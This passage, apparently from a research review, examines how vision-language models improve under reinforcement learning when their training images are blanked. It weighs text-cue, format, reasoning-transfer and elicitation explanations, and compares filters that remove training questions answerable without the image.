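| 3B | CLEVR | +3.52 | +2.52 | 0.72 |
| 7B | Geometry3K | +2.63 | +2.26 | 0.86 |
| 7B | MMR1-V0 | +4.42 | +3.90 | 0.88 |
| 7B | CLEVR | +1.04 | +1.48 | 1.42 |

A share is hard to interpret when both gains are small. In the last row, a difference of less than half a point, which could easily be due to chance, gives a share of 1.42.

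The choice of questions affected scores on these benchmarks more than the presence of images did. Training on MMR1-V0 with every image blank led to higher average scores than training on Geometry3K with real diagrams, by 2.0 points at 3B and 1.3 at 7B. A developer who compared two datasets by benchmark scores alone could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the higher-scoring one had better images.

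Xiang and colleagues chose training questions that need their images. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on about 22,000 questions from ViRL39K and tested them on the vision-dependent part of MathVerse and on MMK12, a set of school mathematics problems. Training with the images hidden often produced a large part of the gain from training with them visible, and in several cases it produced as much or slightly more.

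The share of the improvement that remained when the training images were black could differ greatly between the two tests, MMK12 and MathVerse. Xiang and colleagues measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved after it had largely learned the required answer format. On MMK12, it gained 21.2 points when trained with real images and 19.1 when trained with black ones, a share of 0.90. On MathVerse, the gains were 9.6 and 3.9 points, a share of 0.41. Real images contributed much more to the improvement on MathVerse than on MMK12, even though the training questions were the same.

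Real images helped more clearly in physics. Qwen3-VL-4B did clearly better after normal training than after blind training on two tests: PhyX, which covers physical reasoning about images, and OlympiadBench, a collection of science olympiad problems. Xiang and colleagues suggest that real images can provide a useful training signal for visually demanding physics problems.

Their comparisons on these outside benchmarks use peak gains, meaning the best score a model reached at any checkpoint. They tested the models every five training iterations, and the best of many scores tends to be a lucky one. This inflates both the normal and the blind gain, so the share could be too high or too low.

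### Moving the same problem from text to image

If training with images taught a model to read diagrams, its accuracy should improve most on problems where the necessary information is in the diagram. Xiang and colleagues built SeePhys Pro to make this comparison. Annotators rewrote and redrew 1,000 physics problems in four versions, or levels, each with the same solution and answer.

| Level | What the text contains | What the image contains | Average accuracy of 15 models |
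|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole problem | No image | 49.2% |
| 2 | The quantities and the question | The structure, such as how a circuit is connected | 46.1% |
| 3 | The question | The structure, labels and values | 38.7% |
| 4 | None of the problem | The whole problem, with a handwritten statement beside the diagram | 35.8% |

The largest average drop, 7.4 points, comes when the labels and values move into the diagram and the model has to match each quantity to the right object. The problems did not become harder for people. On a subset of 200 problems, 100 Chinese high-school students scored 54.0% at Level 1 and 56.0% at Level 4.

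Xiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems, once with the real images and once with black ones. They used a method similar to GRPO and sampled four rollouts per question. The last column of the table shows Level 4 accuracy divided by Level 1 accuracy.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Gap in points | Level 4 ÷ Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 | 0.65 |
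| Trained with real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 | 0.59 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 | 0.62 |

The blind-trained model scored higher at both levels, with shares of 1.31 at Level 1 and 1.50 at Level 4. But even if the scores come from all 1,000 problems, its leads of 2.6 and 2.2 points are only about one and a half standard errors, treating the two models' answers as independent samples, so another pair of runs could reverse the order.

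The gap between text and image more than doubled in both runs. Xiang and colleagues argue that better visual grounding would have narrowed it. They attribute most of the improvement to better general physics problem solving, which helps at every level. The improvement at Level 1 supports this, since that level has no image.

However, the wider gap does not show that either model became worse at reading diagrams. If training had multiplied accuracy by the same factor at every level, the gap would still have grown to 6.5 points with real images and 7.4 with black ones, close to the actual 7.5 and 7.9. The ratio in the last column fell slightly, but the untrained model solved so few problems that the drop could be due to chance.

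These runs showed no sign that the real images made the model better at reading diagrams. Xiang and colleagues also tracked the drop from Level 2 to Level 3, where the quantities move into the image. The drop didn't shrink consistently in either run, and the two curves crossed during training.

### A blind test with results like those of blind training

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe "blind experiments" that seem at first to belong with these studies. They report that a 7B model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 55.8% on six mathematical benchmarks with images and 56.3% with text only. They conclude that such training produces "blind reasoners" and use the result to motivate a new training objective.

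According to an appendix, they trained the models on ViRL39K as in their main experiments and removed the images "during evaluation". Their introduction does not make clear whether they removed the images during training, testing or both. Because this is a blind test of normally trained models, it can't show whether those models learned from their training images. They also give no blind score for the untrained model, so one can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the model less dependent on images.

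The DAPO model was also a weak baseline. With images, it scored 55.8%, well below the 62.0% of a 7B model trained with GRPO on the same data and barely above the 54.7% of a 3B model trained with DAPO. The GRPO model did not benefit from losing the images. It dropped to 59.8% with black or white canvases and to 58.3% with text only. (The printed text-only score for this model on MathVista, 34.1%, appears to be a misprint for 62.0%, the value that fits both the printed difference and the average.)

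Even the GRPO result is hard to reconcile with other blind tests of similar models. On MathVista, Gao and colleagues' model fell from 65.5% to 64.8% when canvases replaced the images, while Zhang and colleagues' 7B model fell from 70.0% to 33.4%. On Geometry3K, Gao and colleagues' model fell from 40.2% to 37.8% and Ye and colleagues' 7B model from 48.3% to 12.5%. Gao and colleagues also found that masking parts of the image lowered the untrained 7B model's average by 15.4 points, far more than the GRPO model lost when they removed the whole image.

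In one example from Gao and colleagues, a question about a chart asks how many items sold fewer than five units in at least one store. The response produced without the chart contains the same sales figures for three items as the response produced with it: 6 and 3, 9 and 5, and 5 and 7. They call these figures hallucinated, but a model is very unlikely to guess all six correctly. It may have memorized the question, or the image may have reached it by mistake. Gemini-3-Pro, which shortened the responses for publication, could also have introduced the figures.

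The scores would be much less unusual if the models had been trained blind and then tested with real images. Given the untrained model's average of 43.0%, the GRPO shares would then be 0.88 for canvases and 0.81 for text only, similar to the other 7B results. But the appendix describes a different procedure. Until someone reproduces the experiment, it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning makes models ignore images, and it should not count as a replication of blind training.

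### Where researchers have tried blind training

Every model that Ye, Zhang, Xiang and their colleagues trained belongs to the Qwen family and has between three and seven billion parameters. Xiang and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-VL-4B extend the finding to a newer generation, but not to another developer's models. Apart from CLEVR, the training questions come mainly from mathematics and physics.

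Ye and colleagues also tested two models from other families, Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B, with the images removed, but did not train them. On free-form ViRL39K questions, InternVL3-9B kept 48% of its accuracy without the images, and Gemma-3 kept more. Both models could therefore probably earn reward often during blind training on such questions, but these results do not show how much that training would improve their performance on tests with real images.

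The model family could matter a lot, as it did in some of the text-only experiments with uninformative rewards. A blind-gain share measured on Qwen models may therefore generalize poorly to models with different pretraining data.

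## Competing explanations of the gains from blind training

A blind-trained model can learn only from the question text, the known answers and the reward. Yet its accuracy on tests with real images rises, and researchers have offered several explanations:

- The model learns to exploit cues in the wording or the answer options.
- It learns to put its answer where the checking program can find it.
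- It reacts to something peculiar about blank canvases.
- It gets better at reasoning in general, and so does more with what it sees in the test images.
- Training makes it use abilities it already had, whatever the reward measured.

Several of these could be true of the same model. Only the use of text cues is a text-only shortcut.

### Cues left in the text

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with black images and deleted a growing share of the text in the training questions. The model's best gain on MathVerse was about 26.6 points with 25% of the text deleted, but almost zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, the gain fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. Results on two physics benchmarks, SeePhys Pro and PhysReason, were noisier, but deleting all the text again left almost no gain.

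Blind gains therefore need the question text, but this doesn't show what the model learns from it. Without the words "Triangle ABC has a right angle at C. Find AB", the model loses both the hint that the answer is probably a whole number and any reason to practise the Pythagorean theorem. The gain would disappear with the text whether it came from a shortcut or from better reasoning, and Xiang and colleagues list "generic reasoning practice" alongside answer priors and problem style. Deleting the text as well as the image also makes correct answers rare. Few groups of rollouts then contain both right and wrong answers, so the model gets little feedback on correctness.

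Xiang and colleagues also deleted one kind of text at a time: background, statements of knowledge, formulas, numbers, answer options or the question clause. In mathematics, the answer options visibly contributed to the gain, especially for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMK12 and MathVerse. In physics, deleting numbers, options or formulas sometimes reduced the gain, but most single deletions left some of it. They conclude that the model draws on many weak cues rather than one strong one.

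The effect of the options has two possible causes. Options can reveal what is in the diagram, as 6, 8, 10 and 14 do in the triangle problem. They also let a model that guesses be right a quarter of the time, which gives it more rewarded rollouts to learn from, including some with sound reasoning. Replacing the wrong options with random numbers would remove most of the first cause and keep the second.

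### Answer format

A checking program marks a correct answer wrong if it can't find the answer in the response. A model can learn without images to write answers in a form the program can find, so a gain from blind training might reflect only better formatting.

Xiang and colleagues found that blind training improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 19.1 points on MMK12 and 3.9 on MathVerse after its format reward had reached 90%. If about 10% of its test answers were still in the wrong format at that stage, correcting them could add at most about 10 points. In that case, better formatting can't explain the whole gain on MMK12, but it could in principle explain the gain on MathVerse.

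In Ye and colleagues' tests on Geometry3K, a program could extract an answer from the untrained 3B model's response to 497 of the 601 questions. On those 497, accuracy rose by 20.0 points after training with real diagrams, 10.7 after training with no image and 10.1 after training with grey canvases. The blind-gain shares were 0.54 with no image and 0.51 with grey canvases, close to the 0.57 and 0.52 for the whole test.

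The other 104 questions make up 17% of the test, but the reported averages imply that they account for about a third of the gain from grey canvases, or about 25 of 75 additional correct answers. Some of that third must be due to better reasoning, because an answer has to be correct as well as readable to count. Ye and colleagues call the split descriptive and don't claim that it measures how much of the gain comes from format.

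### Blank canvases

Xiang and colleagues also varied the share of blacked-out training images from 10% to 90%. They argued that if the black images caused the gains, the gains should change steadily as the share rose. The best gains within the first 200 updates were positive but followed no steady trend. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the runs also contained real images, which would produce gains anyway, and taking the best of many noisy scores can easily hide a trend.

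Better evidence comes from runs that used no blank canvas, since a canvas can't explain the gains in those runs. Ye and colleagues' 3B model gained slightly more from training with no image than from training with grey canvases, and the randomly chosen diagrams that Zhang and colleagues used worked about as well as blank images.

### Better reasoning about what the model sees

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRPO mainly strengthens the language model's existing reasoning ability. Even with blank images, training rewards the few rollouts that reach the right answer through partly sound reasoning. They add that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, which would explain why training on thousands of questions with missing images doesn't damage it.

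Under this explanation, a gain from blind training does not necessarily come from a shortcut, because the model can apply the same reasoning to the content of real images.

Zhang and colleagues infer that blind training teaches general reasoning, not a habit of imitating invented content, because it gives no clear advantage on blind tests. With blank images, their 3B models averaged 25.5% after blind training and 26.1% after normal training, and their 7B models averaged 31.5% and 30.7%. But normal training also rewards text-only shortcuts, so both models may have learned the same ones. The comparison shows only that hiding the images during training doesn't teach many more shortcuts.

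### Reinforcement learning on text alone

Training on text questions that are complete without an image shows more directly whether reasoning transfers to images. The model doesn't have to invent missing facts, and the questions' wording has little to do with the visual benchmarks.

In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. One run used 40,000 text-only mathematics questions and another used 65,000 questions with images. They then trained the text-only model further on either the same mixed image questions or about 15,000 geometry problems with diagrams. The table shows percentage accuracy on five benchmarks with images.

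| Training | OlympiadBench | MathVision | MathVerse | MMStar | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.28 | 23.59 | 34.64 | 51.40 | 60.70 |
| Image questions | 11.80 | 24.74 | 38.45 | 58.76 | 64.20 |
| Text only | 15.62 | 25.76 | 38.83 | 55.15 | 61.40 |
| Text only, then image questions | 15.62 | 26.35 | 41.55 | 58.03 | 63.20 |
| Text only, then geometry diagrams | 14.63 | 26.84 | 41.80 | 54.39 | 59.00 |

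Text-only training raised every score. Compared with training with images, it did as well on MathVerse and better on OlympiadBench, but worse on MMStar and MathVista, which rely less on long calculations. The paper reports a higher overall average for text-only training, 39.35% against 38.71%. However, the five scores printed for the image-trained model average 39.59%, so either the reported average or one of the scores is wrong, and the ranking is uncertain. The two runs also used different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

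The gain of 3.75 points on MMStar may partly come from text-only training repairing the model's performance when it is prompted to reason step by step. LMM-R1 used that kind of prompt, which lowered the untrained 3B model's starting score. Ye and colleagues measured 55.4% for the same untrained model with images, slightly more than the text-trained model scored in LMM-R1. The gain would otherwise seem to be good evidence of transfer, because the untrained model does no better than chance on MMStar without images.

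Liu and colleagues tested text-only reinforcement learning on the 7B model while developing X-Reasoner. Without the supervised stage that the final model received, training on mathematics questions raised accuracy from 38.3% to 40.6% on MMMU-Pro and from 41.8% to 44.4% on the NEJM Image Challenge, a set of medical questions with images. On MathVision, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 28.1% and the average response grew from 293 to 580 words. Training on medical text instead raised MathVision accuracy to 26.2% with no change in response length, so longer responses don't explain every gain.

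MathVision is a weak test of whether a model has become better at using images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an untrained model of the same size scored 27.7% with images and 22.4% with blank ones. The gains on the two medical and general tests are stronger evidence, but they are small and reported without confidence intervals.

Supervised training on text can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cite *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of "cold starts" (supervised training before reinforcement learning), as finding that purely textual reasoning data can improve visual reasoning. They note that the text in that study describes the whole task, whereas in their own experiments a geometry question without its diagram gives only part of it. The finding shows that reasoning learned from text can transfer to images, but not that blind training works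 the same way.

### Replacing the diagram with a fixed description

One of Ye and colleagues' tests comes closer to separating reasoning from perception. For the Geometry3K-trained 3B models, they replaced each test diagram with a caption from the untrained model, so every model received the same description. Reading diagrams better can't raise accuracy on this test. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

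| Training input | Test: real diagram | Test: caption | Test: no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +10.3 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | +10.2 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +7.1 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvases | +12.5 | +5.7 | +3.2 |

Even the model trained with real diagrams gained 10.3 points on captions, which means much of what it learned does not depend on reading a diagram. Blind training produced 55–69% of that gain.

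If blind training improves reasoning about available facts, as the transfer account holds, the gain should be larger with a caption than with no image. It was larger by 2.5 points after training with grey canvases and by 2.7 points after training with no image. But the difference almost disappeared in the third run of each condition, so these results support the transfer account only modestly.

The blind-trained models gained about nine points more when tested with the real diagrams than with no image. The captions may have left out too many lengths and angles. Even models trained on captions answered only 31% of the questions correctly when tested with captions, which suggests that the captions limit how accurate a model can be.

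Blind training may also have changed how the model uses images. Before any reinforcement learning, the 3B model was more accurate with its own captions (21.0%) than with the diagrams (17.5%). The difference is only about 21 questions, but it suggests that the model could describe some facts in a diagram that it failed to use when answering from the diagram itself. If so, training could improve accuracy by teaching the model to use facts it could already read.

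### Abilities the model already had

This explanation has a precedent in text-only mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), as Ye and colleagues summarize it, found that some Qwen models improve under random or even incorrect rewards. If a reward that carries no information about the right answer can raise scores, training on questions with missing images might too. Researchers disagree about how far the effect is specific to Qwen, the model family used in all three main blind-training studies.

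The direct test would be to train a vision-language model with random rewards and then measure its accuracy with real images. Ye, Zhang, Xiang and their colleagues did not do this in their blind-training comparisons, which all rewarded correct answers.

The closest thing to training on format reward alone is a run in which correct answers were so rare that the model earned almost no other reward. Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model for 30 steps on their corpus of coordinate plots, replacing every plot with a grey canvas. The share of correct answers was 0.08% at the first step and 3.1% at the last, while the format reward rose from 0.87 to its maximum of 1. They then tested the model on real plots with 8, 12 and 20 points. Its accuracy changed by +0.5, +2.0 and −4.0 percentage points respectively, none of them clearly different from zero.

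So a reinforcement learning run that mostly taught format did not bring out a hidden ability to read these plots. This counts against the idea that almost any training would raise visual scores, and against format as a general explanation of the gains. It doesn't rule out elicitation in geometry, because the run was shorter than the 100-step Geometry3K runs, it tested a different skill, and a format reward doesn't reinforce random answers the way a random reward does.

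Xiang and colleagues' experiment with all the text deleted also suggests that blind gains require questions on which the model sometimes earns reward for a correct answer. These rewards could still work by elicitation, if they reinforce rollouts that use abilities the model already had but seldom applied.

### What images add after text training

*What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which separates perception from reasoning, finds that multimodal reinforcement learning after strong textual training mainly improves perception. This seems to conflict with the claim that multimodal reinforcement learning mainly improves reasoning, but the order of training may explain the difference. A model that has already learned to reason from text has less to gain in reasoning, so later training with images has more room to improve how it reads them.

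The later training stages in LMM-R1 partly fit this explanation. Further training on mixed image questions raised the score of the model trained only on text by 2.9 points on MMStar and 1.8 on MathVista, where text-only training had lagged, and did not change its score on OlympiadBench. But it also raised the MathVerse score by 2.7 points. Further training on geometry diagrams instead raised the MathVerse score by 3.0 points and lowered the MathVista score by 2.4, so the choice of questions mattered as well as the presence of images.

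LMM-R1 had no matching later stage with the images hidden, so some of the improvement might have appeared without them, even on scores that measure perception. Ye and colleagues' 3B models became much better at reading the value of a marked point after blind training, though they were shown no plots or diagrams during that training.

### Shortcuts and transfer on questions with little text

The controls rule out blank canvases as the cause and show that format explains only part of the gains. Text cues, better reasoning and elicitation remain possible explanations. Their importance probably varies by test, since most of the gain from blind training on Geometry3K depends on having the image at test time, while the 7B model's average gain on Zhang and colleagues' four benchmarks does not.

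Questions with little text should separate these explanations more clearly. A model that has learned to exploit wording will gain little on them, and whatever it gains will remain when the image is removed. A model that has learned to reason better, or to use the visual information it already extracts, should still gain when the facts are in the diagram, and should lose that gain when the diagram is removed.

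Zhang and colleagues' results for MathVerse allow a rough test. The table shows the 7B model's gains in percentage points after training on Geometry3K.

| MathVerse version | Normal training, real test images | Blind training, real test images | Blind training, blank test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | +4.95 | +3.94 | +1.77 |
| Text-lite | +1.90 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Vision-intensive | +0.76 | −0.76 | +0.51 |
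| Vision-dominant | +1.65 | +1.40 | +2.16 |
| Vision-only (inferred) | +2.5 | +13.5 | −4.3 |

In the first four rows, blind training clearly helped only on the version with the most text, as expected if the model had learned a text shortcut. But more than half of that gain disappeared when the images were blank, which is more consistent with transfer. Normal training also did little for the other three versions. Each version has about 790 problems, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and noise could easily hide a small transfer effect.

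The last row covers the version that prints the question on the diagram. Zhang and colleagues don't list its scores separately, but they can be calculated from the overall MathVerse score if that is a plain average of five equally large versions. With blank images, the calculated scores are near zero for both trained models, as expected when the prompt contains no question. With real images, they are 30.7% before training, 33.2% after normal training and 44.2% after blind training.

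A gain of 13.5 points is far too large to be sampling noise, and the model can't have got it from question text in the prompt. But it could still have read the question printed in the image and exploited its wording without using the rest of the figure. It is also unclear why training on blank images should help so much more than training on real ones, and this is a single run. The 6.6-point gain that Xiang and colleagues' blind-trained model made on SeePhys Pro when the whole problem was in the image could also have come from the wording of the printed question.

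Ye and colleagues' counterfactual pairs remove that ambiguity, because a text-only shortcut can't raise pair accuracy. Blind training raised their 3B models' pair accuracy by more than ten percentage points when an arrow marked the point to read, so it did improve the use of a visual skill. Pair accuracy fell slightly when the models had to find a named point instead.

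## Training sets solvable without vision, and filters that remove such questions

Developers can run blind tests on training data as well as on benchmarks. They can measure how many training questions a model can answer without the image, then remove those questions.

### How much of a training set models can answer blind

Ye and colleagues ran blind tests on questions from two public datasets, ViRL39K and Geometry3K. The models in the table had not yet gone through the researchers' own reinforcement learning. The last column shows naive retention.

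| Questions | Model | With image | Without image | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL39K, free-form (2,789) | Gemma-3 | 43.0% | 31.2% | 0.73 |
| ViRL39K, free-form (2,789) | InternVL3-9B | 26.9% | 13.0% | 0.48 |
| ViRL39K, all formats (4,239) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 25.0% | 0.49 |
| Geometry3K (601) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Geometry3K (601) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 8.0% (grey canvas) | 0.34 |

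The share of accuracy a model keeps without the image depends on the model as well as the dataset. On the same free-form questions, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B about half. The image improved their accuracy by similar amounts, 11.8 and 13.9 points respectively. Gemma-3 kept a larger share mainly because it answered far more questions correctly from the text.

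The third row includes 1,215 multiple-choice questions. If they have about as many options as those in the sample used for the first two rows, guessing alone would account for about 8 of the 25 points. Geometry3K is harder to answer blind, probably because many of its measurements appear only in the diagrams. Even so, blind training on it produced about half of the normal gain at 3B.

The image-swap study by Zafar, Murali and Vashist gives a rough comparison for medical images. Before reinforcement learning on PMC-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored little better than chance on its four-option questions when grey canvases replaced the images. After that training, its blind score rose by 19 points. A blind test of the untrained model would have suggested that the dataset was nearly free of shortcuts, because such a test finds only the shortcuts the model can already use, and it can learn more during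 training.

### How the text gives the answer away

Some questions state in words everything that the image shows. Xiang and colleagues print the text-only version of one such problem, in which a rope runs over two pulleys at the top corners of a cart, with a weight hanging from each end. The text gives the positions of the pulleys, both masses (2 kg), the coefficient of friction (0.2) and the cart's acceleration, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. A sketch of the cart would add nothing needed for the solution. In another of their problems, the text states only that a particle enters a magnetic field horizontally, and the solver must find its speed using an angle and a distance given in the figure.

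These problems are from the researchers' benchmark, but their physics training set comes from the same pool of textbooks, exams and public datasets. The training problems weren't redrawn to separate text from image, as the benchmark problems were, so their text may repeat some or all of what the figure shows.

Answer options can reveal intermediate results and so leave a model less to work out. In another problem from the benchmark, an object hangs from two strings in an accelerating cart, and the model must choose the correct statements about the tensions. Three of the four options give a tension of √5 mg, and the fourth is that string 2 has no tension. A model can infer from these options that one string may carry the whole load, and how large that load is. Two of the options also support each other, because if string 2 is slack when the cart accelerates to the right, string 1 must carry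 the whole load, as the other option states.

Other questions have common answers that a model can give from general knowledge. In *VisNec*, Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the colour of grass, and they found one in a public dataset that asks whether a cow's horn is large or small.

A common answer can also be specific to one dataset, in which case no single question shows that it is common. Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on questions about coordinates, which had only 14 possible answers, with grey canvases in place of the plots. Before training, the model answered every one of these questions with 0, which was never correct. After 30 steps, it had switched to a default answer that did occur in the data, and it got 11 of 200 test questions right without seeing a plot.

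### Comparing success with and without the image

A single blind attempt can succeed by luck. Ye and colleagues therefore sampled 16 answers to each question with its image and 16 without, using the untrained 7B model. If b is the share of correct answers with the image and q the share without it, their measure of visual necessity is

$$\Delta q = b - q$$

On average, the image raised the success rate by about 12.6 percentage points on 4,096 questions from ViRL39K and by 24.9 on 2,880 questions built to require images.

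They used these results to describe the data and didn't remove any questions. To turn the measurement into a filter, a developer has to choose a threshold, which is difficult with 16 samples.

If a model answers a four-option question correctly in 5 of 16 blind attempts, that is only weak evidence of a shortcut. Random guessing gives 4 correct answers on average, and at least 5 in 37% of cases. The 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 14% to 56%, which includes both pure guessing and a fairly reliable shortcut. A filter that removed every question with 5 or more correct blind answers would discard about 7,400 of 20,000 four-option questions whose text contains no clue. With a threshold of 8, it would discard about 540.

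For a free-form question with many possible answers, 5 correct answers out of 16 would be strong evidence that the question can be answered from its text alone. A filter that uses one threshold for both formats will remove too many multiple-choice questions or too few free-form ones.

Taking more samples doesn't rule out every kind of lucky guess. A model that always picks option B when it has no image will be right 16 times out of 16 on about a quarter of the questions. Shuffling the options between attempts would expose this habit, because the correct answer would move.

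Two very different questions can also have the same difference Δq. If a model answers a question correctly in 15 of 16 attempts with the image and 13 of 16 without it, Δq is 0.125. Δq is also 0.125 if the model is right twice with the image and never without it. The first question can usually be answered from the text alone, while the second is hard and needs the image. A filter has to consider b and q separately to distinguish them.

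Sampling is also expensive. Thirty-two responses to each of the 39,000 questions in ViRL39K would come to about 1.2 million responses before training began.

### Filters that count correct blind answers

Most filters use fewer attempts. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a model generates its own training questions from unlabelled images. It converts each image into a structured record, such as a table of a chart's values, and a fixed program uses the record to write a question and calculate the answer. A copy of the model then tries to answer the question four times without the image, and the filter drops the question if at least three of these attempts succeed.

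A separate check removes questions that are too easy or too hard. The model to be trained answers each question eight times with the image, and the question stays only if some answers are right and some are wrong, as GRPO requires.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRScaffold*, filtered questions using two text-only models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, instead of repeated attempts. They wrote questions about crowded rooms and street scenes, removed only those that both models answered correctly, and kept 80.2%. The data serve as a benchmark and for supervised fine-tuning, not for reinforcement learning.

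The table compares these rules with the stricter one that Asadi and colleagues used to clean benchmarks, and with the threshold of 8 from the worked example. It assumes all attempts are independent. The middle column shows the chance of wrongly removing a four-option question whose text contains no clue. The last column shows the chance of wrongly keeping a question that every model answers correctly from the text 80% of the time.

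| Rule for removing a question | Wrongly removes | Wrongly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 4 blind attempts correct (Heakl and colleagues) | 5% | 18% |
| Both of two models correct (Shi and colleagues) | 6% | 36% |
| Any of three models correct (Asadi and colleagues) | 58% | 1% |
| At least 8 of 16 blind attempts correct | 3% | 0.1% |

More samples reduce both types of error. With only two to four attempts, a rule that avoids one type will make many errors of the other. The strict rule may be worthwhile for a benchmark, where a few hundred good questions can be enough, but losing more than half of the sound questions is a large loss for training data.

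Real attempts aren't independent. If two language models tend to pick the same options, they will both guess correctly more often than the 6% in the table. They will also both fail on some questions that another model could answer from the text.

### Removing questions that a caption can answer

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) filters out questions that a model can answer from a caption of the image. One model sees the image and the question and writes a detailed caption, with instructions to describe only what is visible and not to answer. Another model then tries five times to answer from the question and the caption alone. The researchers remove the question if at least three attempts are correct. They used the filter to build a benchmark of 1,200 problems that tests whether models benefit from drawing on images as they reason.

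This filter removes many questions that need their images. In the drawn version of the triangle problem, a good caption would state that the legs are 6 and 8, and the second model could then calculate 10. The filter would discard the question even though answering it requires the diagram or a description of it.

Ye and colleagues measured this difference on plots with eight labelled points. Their untrained 7B model answered 66.0% of the questions correctly with the plot, 58.0% with only a caption, and 0% with a grey canvas or no image. A larger model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. On plots with 20 points, which are harder to describe fully, accuracy was 47.0% with the plot and 18.5% with a caption. A caption filter therefore favours images that are hard to put into words. That suits a benchmark about drawing on images, but in training it would discard questions that can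 teach a model to read a diagram.

Yan and colleagues also rewrote many questions, removing the answer options where possible so that each question had a single free-form answer. Only 127 of the 1,200 problems still list candidates, because the candidates are part of the problem. When the options are the only source of the shortcut, rewriting has an advantage over filtering because the developer keeps a useful question. For example, removing the options 6, 8, 10 and 14 from the triangle problem turns it back into the drawn version.

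### Asking a model whether the image is necessary

A developer can also ask a model to judge whether a question needs its image, instead of testing whether a model can answer it blind. Xiang and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, which kept about 8,000 of 38,000 physics problems (21%) and about 22,000 of the 39,000 questions in ViRL39K (56%). Blind training still raised accuracy on both filtered sets.

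Lucky guesses don't mislead a judge, since it doesn't have to match the correct answer. But its decisions depend on the definition of "necessary" it uses. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory in vision-language models, uses a prompt that instructs its judge to mark a question as unanswerable from text if the text doesn't explicitly contain the answer, even if the judge can make an educated guess.

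Under that rule, the judge would pass the question about the colour of grass, because the fact that grass is green isn't in the question. It would probably also pass the triangle problem with revealing options. *MemLens* claims the filter guarantees that a strong text-only model can't solve the benchmark by guessing, but the judge is prompted to ignore this possibility. The rule removes questions with repeated conditions but leaves those with common answers. Checking how many of the latter remain would require a blind test.

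### VisNec and instruction tuning

Dong and colleagues measure visual necessity without sampling any answers. They give the model the correct answer and calculate its loss, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. Their VisNec score is the loss without the image minus the loss with it:

$$S = \mathcal{L}(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{answer} \mid \text{text, image})$$

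The calculation without the image replaces the image tokens with padding that the model cannot attend to. Both losses are averages over the answer's tokens. With natural logarithms, a score of 3.47 means the image makes each token about 32 times as probable on average.

That was the score of an example whose task is to describe regions given only by their coordinates, which is impossible without the image. The example with the cow's horn scored 0.21, so the image made little difference. A third example scored −1.21 because its answers were wrong and the image made them less probable. One answer described an indoor scene as outdoors, and another gave the position of a happy woman in a picture with no woman in it.

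The difference between the text-only loss and the loss with the image is a better measure of whether the answer depends on the image than the text-only loss alone. The text-only loss can also be high because the answer is unusually worded or wrong.

The researchers sort the questions into 20 clusters by topic, discard any that score zero or less, and take the highest-scoring ones from each cluster. Without the clusters, geometry questions would crowd out tasks such as reading printed text, which tend to score lower.

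The experiments with VisNec used instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and answers. Models started from an early version of LLaVA-1.5 and were trained on either a full dataset or the 15% that VisNec selected. On LLaVA-665K, which has about 665,000 examples, training on the selected part gave 100.2% of the performance of full training, averaged over ten benchmarks. On Vision-Flan, which has 186,000 examples, it gave 115.8%. Every model made a single pass through its data, so those trained on the selected data also had only about 15% as many updates.

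These results show that much of the data was unnecessary for the benchmark scores, but there are several reasons for caution about why:

- VisNec removes wrong answers as well as questions that don't need their images. Cleaner data could explain part of the gain.
- The percentages are averages of each score relative to full training. A benchmark on which the fully trained model did badly can raise such an average a lot.
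- The average measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models came to depend more on images.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a model rarely sees inputs with the image blocked, which may distort the blind loss. They argue that this doesn't matter because they only rank examples within a cluster, so any systematic error cancels out. But the error cancels only if it is similar for every example in the cluster. Ranking also doesn't protect the rule that discards scores of zero or less, because that threshold is absolute. If blocking the image inflates every blind loss, examples that don't need their images will score above zero. The cow's horn example scored above zero, and only its low rank would keep it out of the selected data.

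The VisNec score may also be a poor guide for RLVR. If the image raises the probability of a short correct answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, the question scores about 4.6, higher than the example with the coordinates. But the model would still answer correctly only once in a hundred attempts, and about 95% of groups of five rollouts would contain no correct answer. Δq is only about 0.01. Ye and colleagues use sampled answers because the verifier rewards those.

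### Does filtering change what reinforcement learning teaches?

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the full dataset and another on the filtered one, with the same number of updates, and then compare their performance with real images, in blind tests and on counterfactual pairs. Several experiments come close to this design.

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on all 38,000 physics problems and separately on the 8,000 selected ones, and accuracy rose in both cases. Their data would have allowed a matched comparison, but they trained on the full set only to check its quality and used different response-length settings for the two runs.

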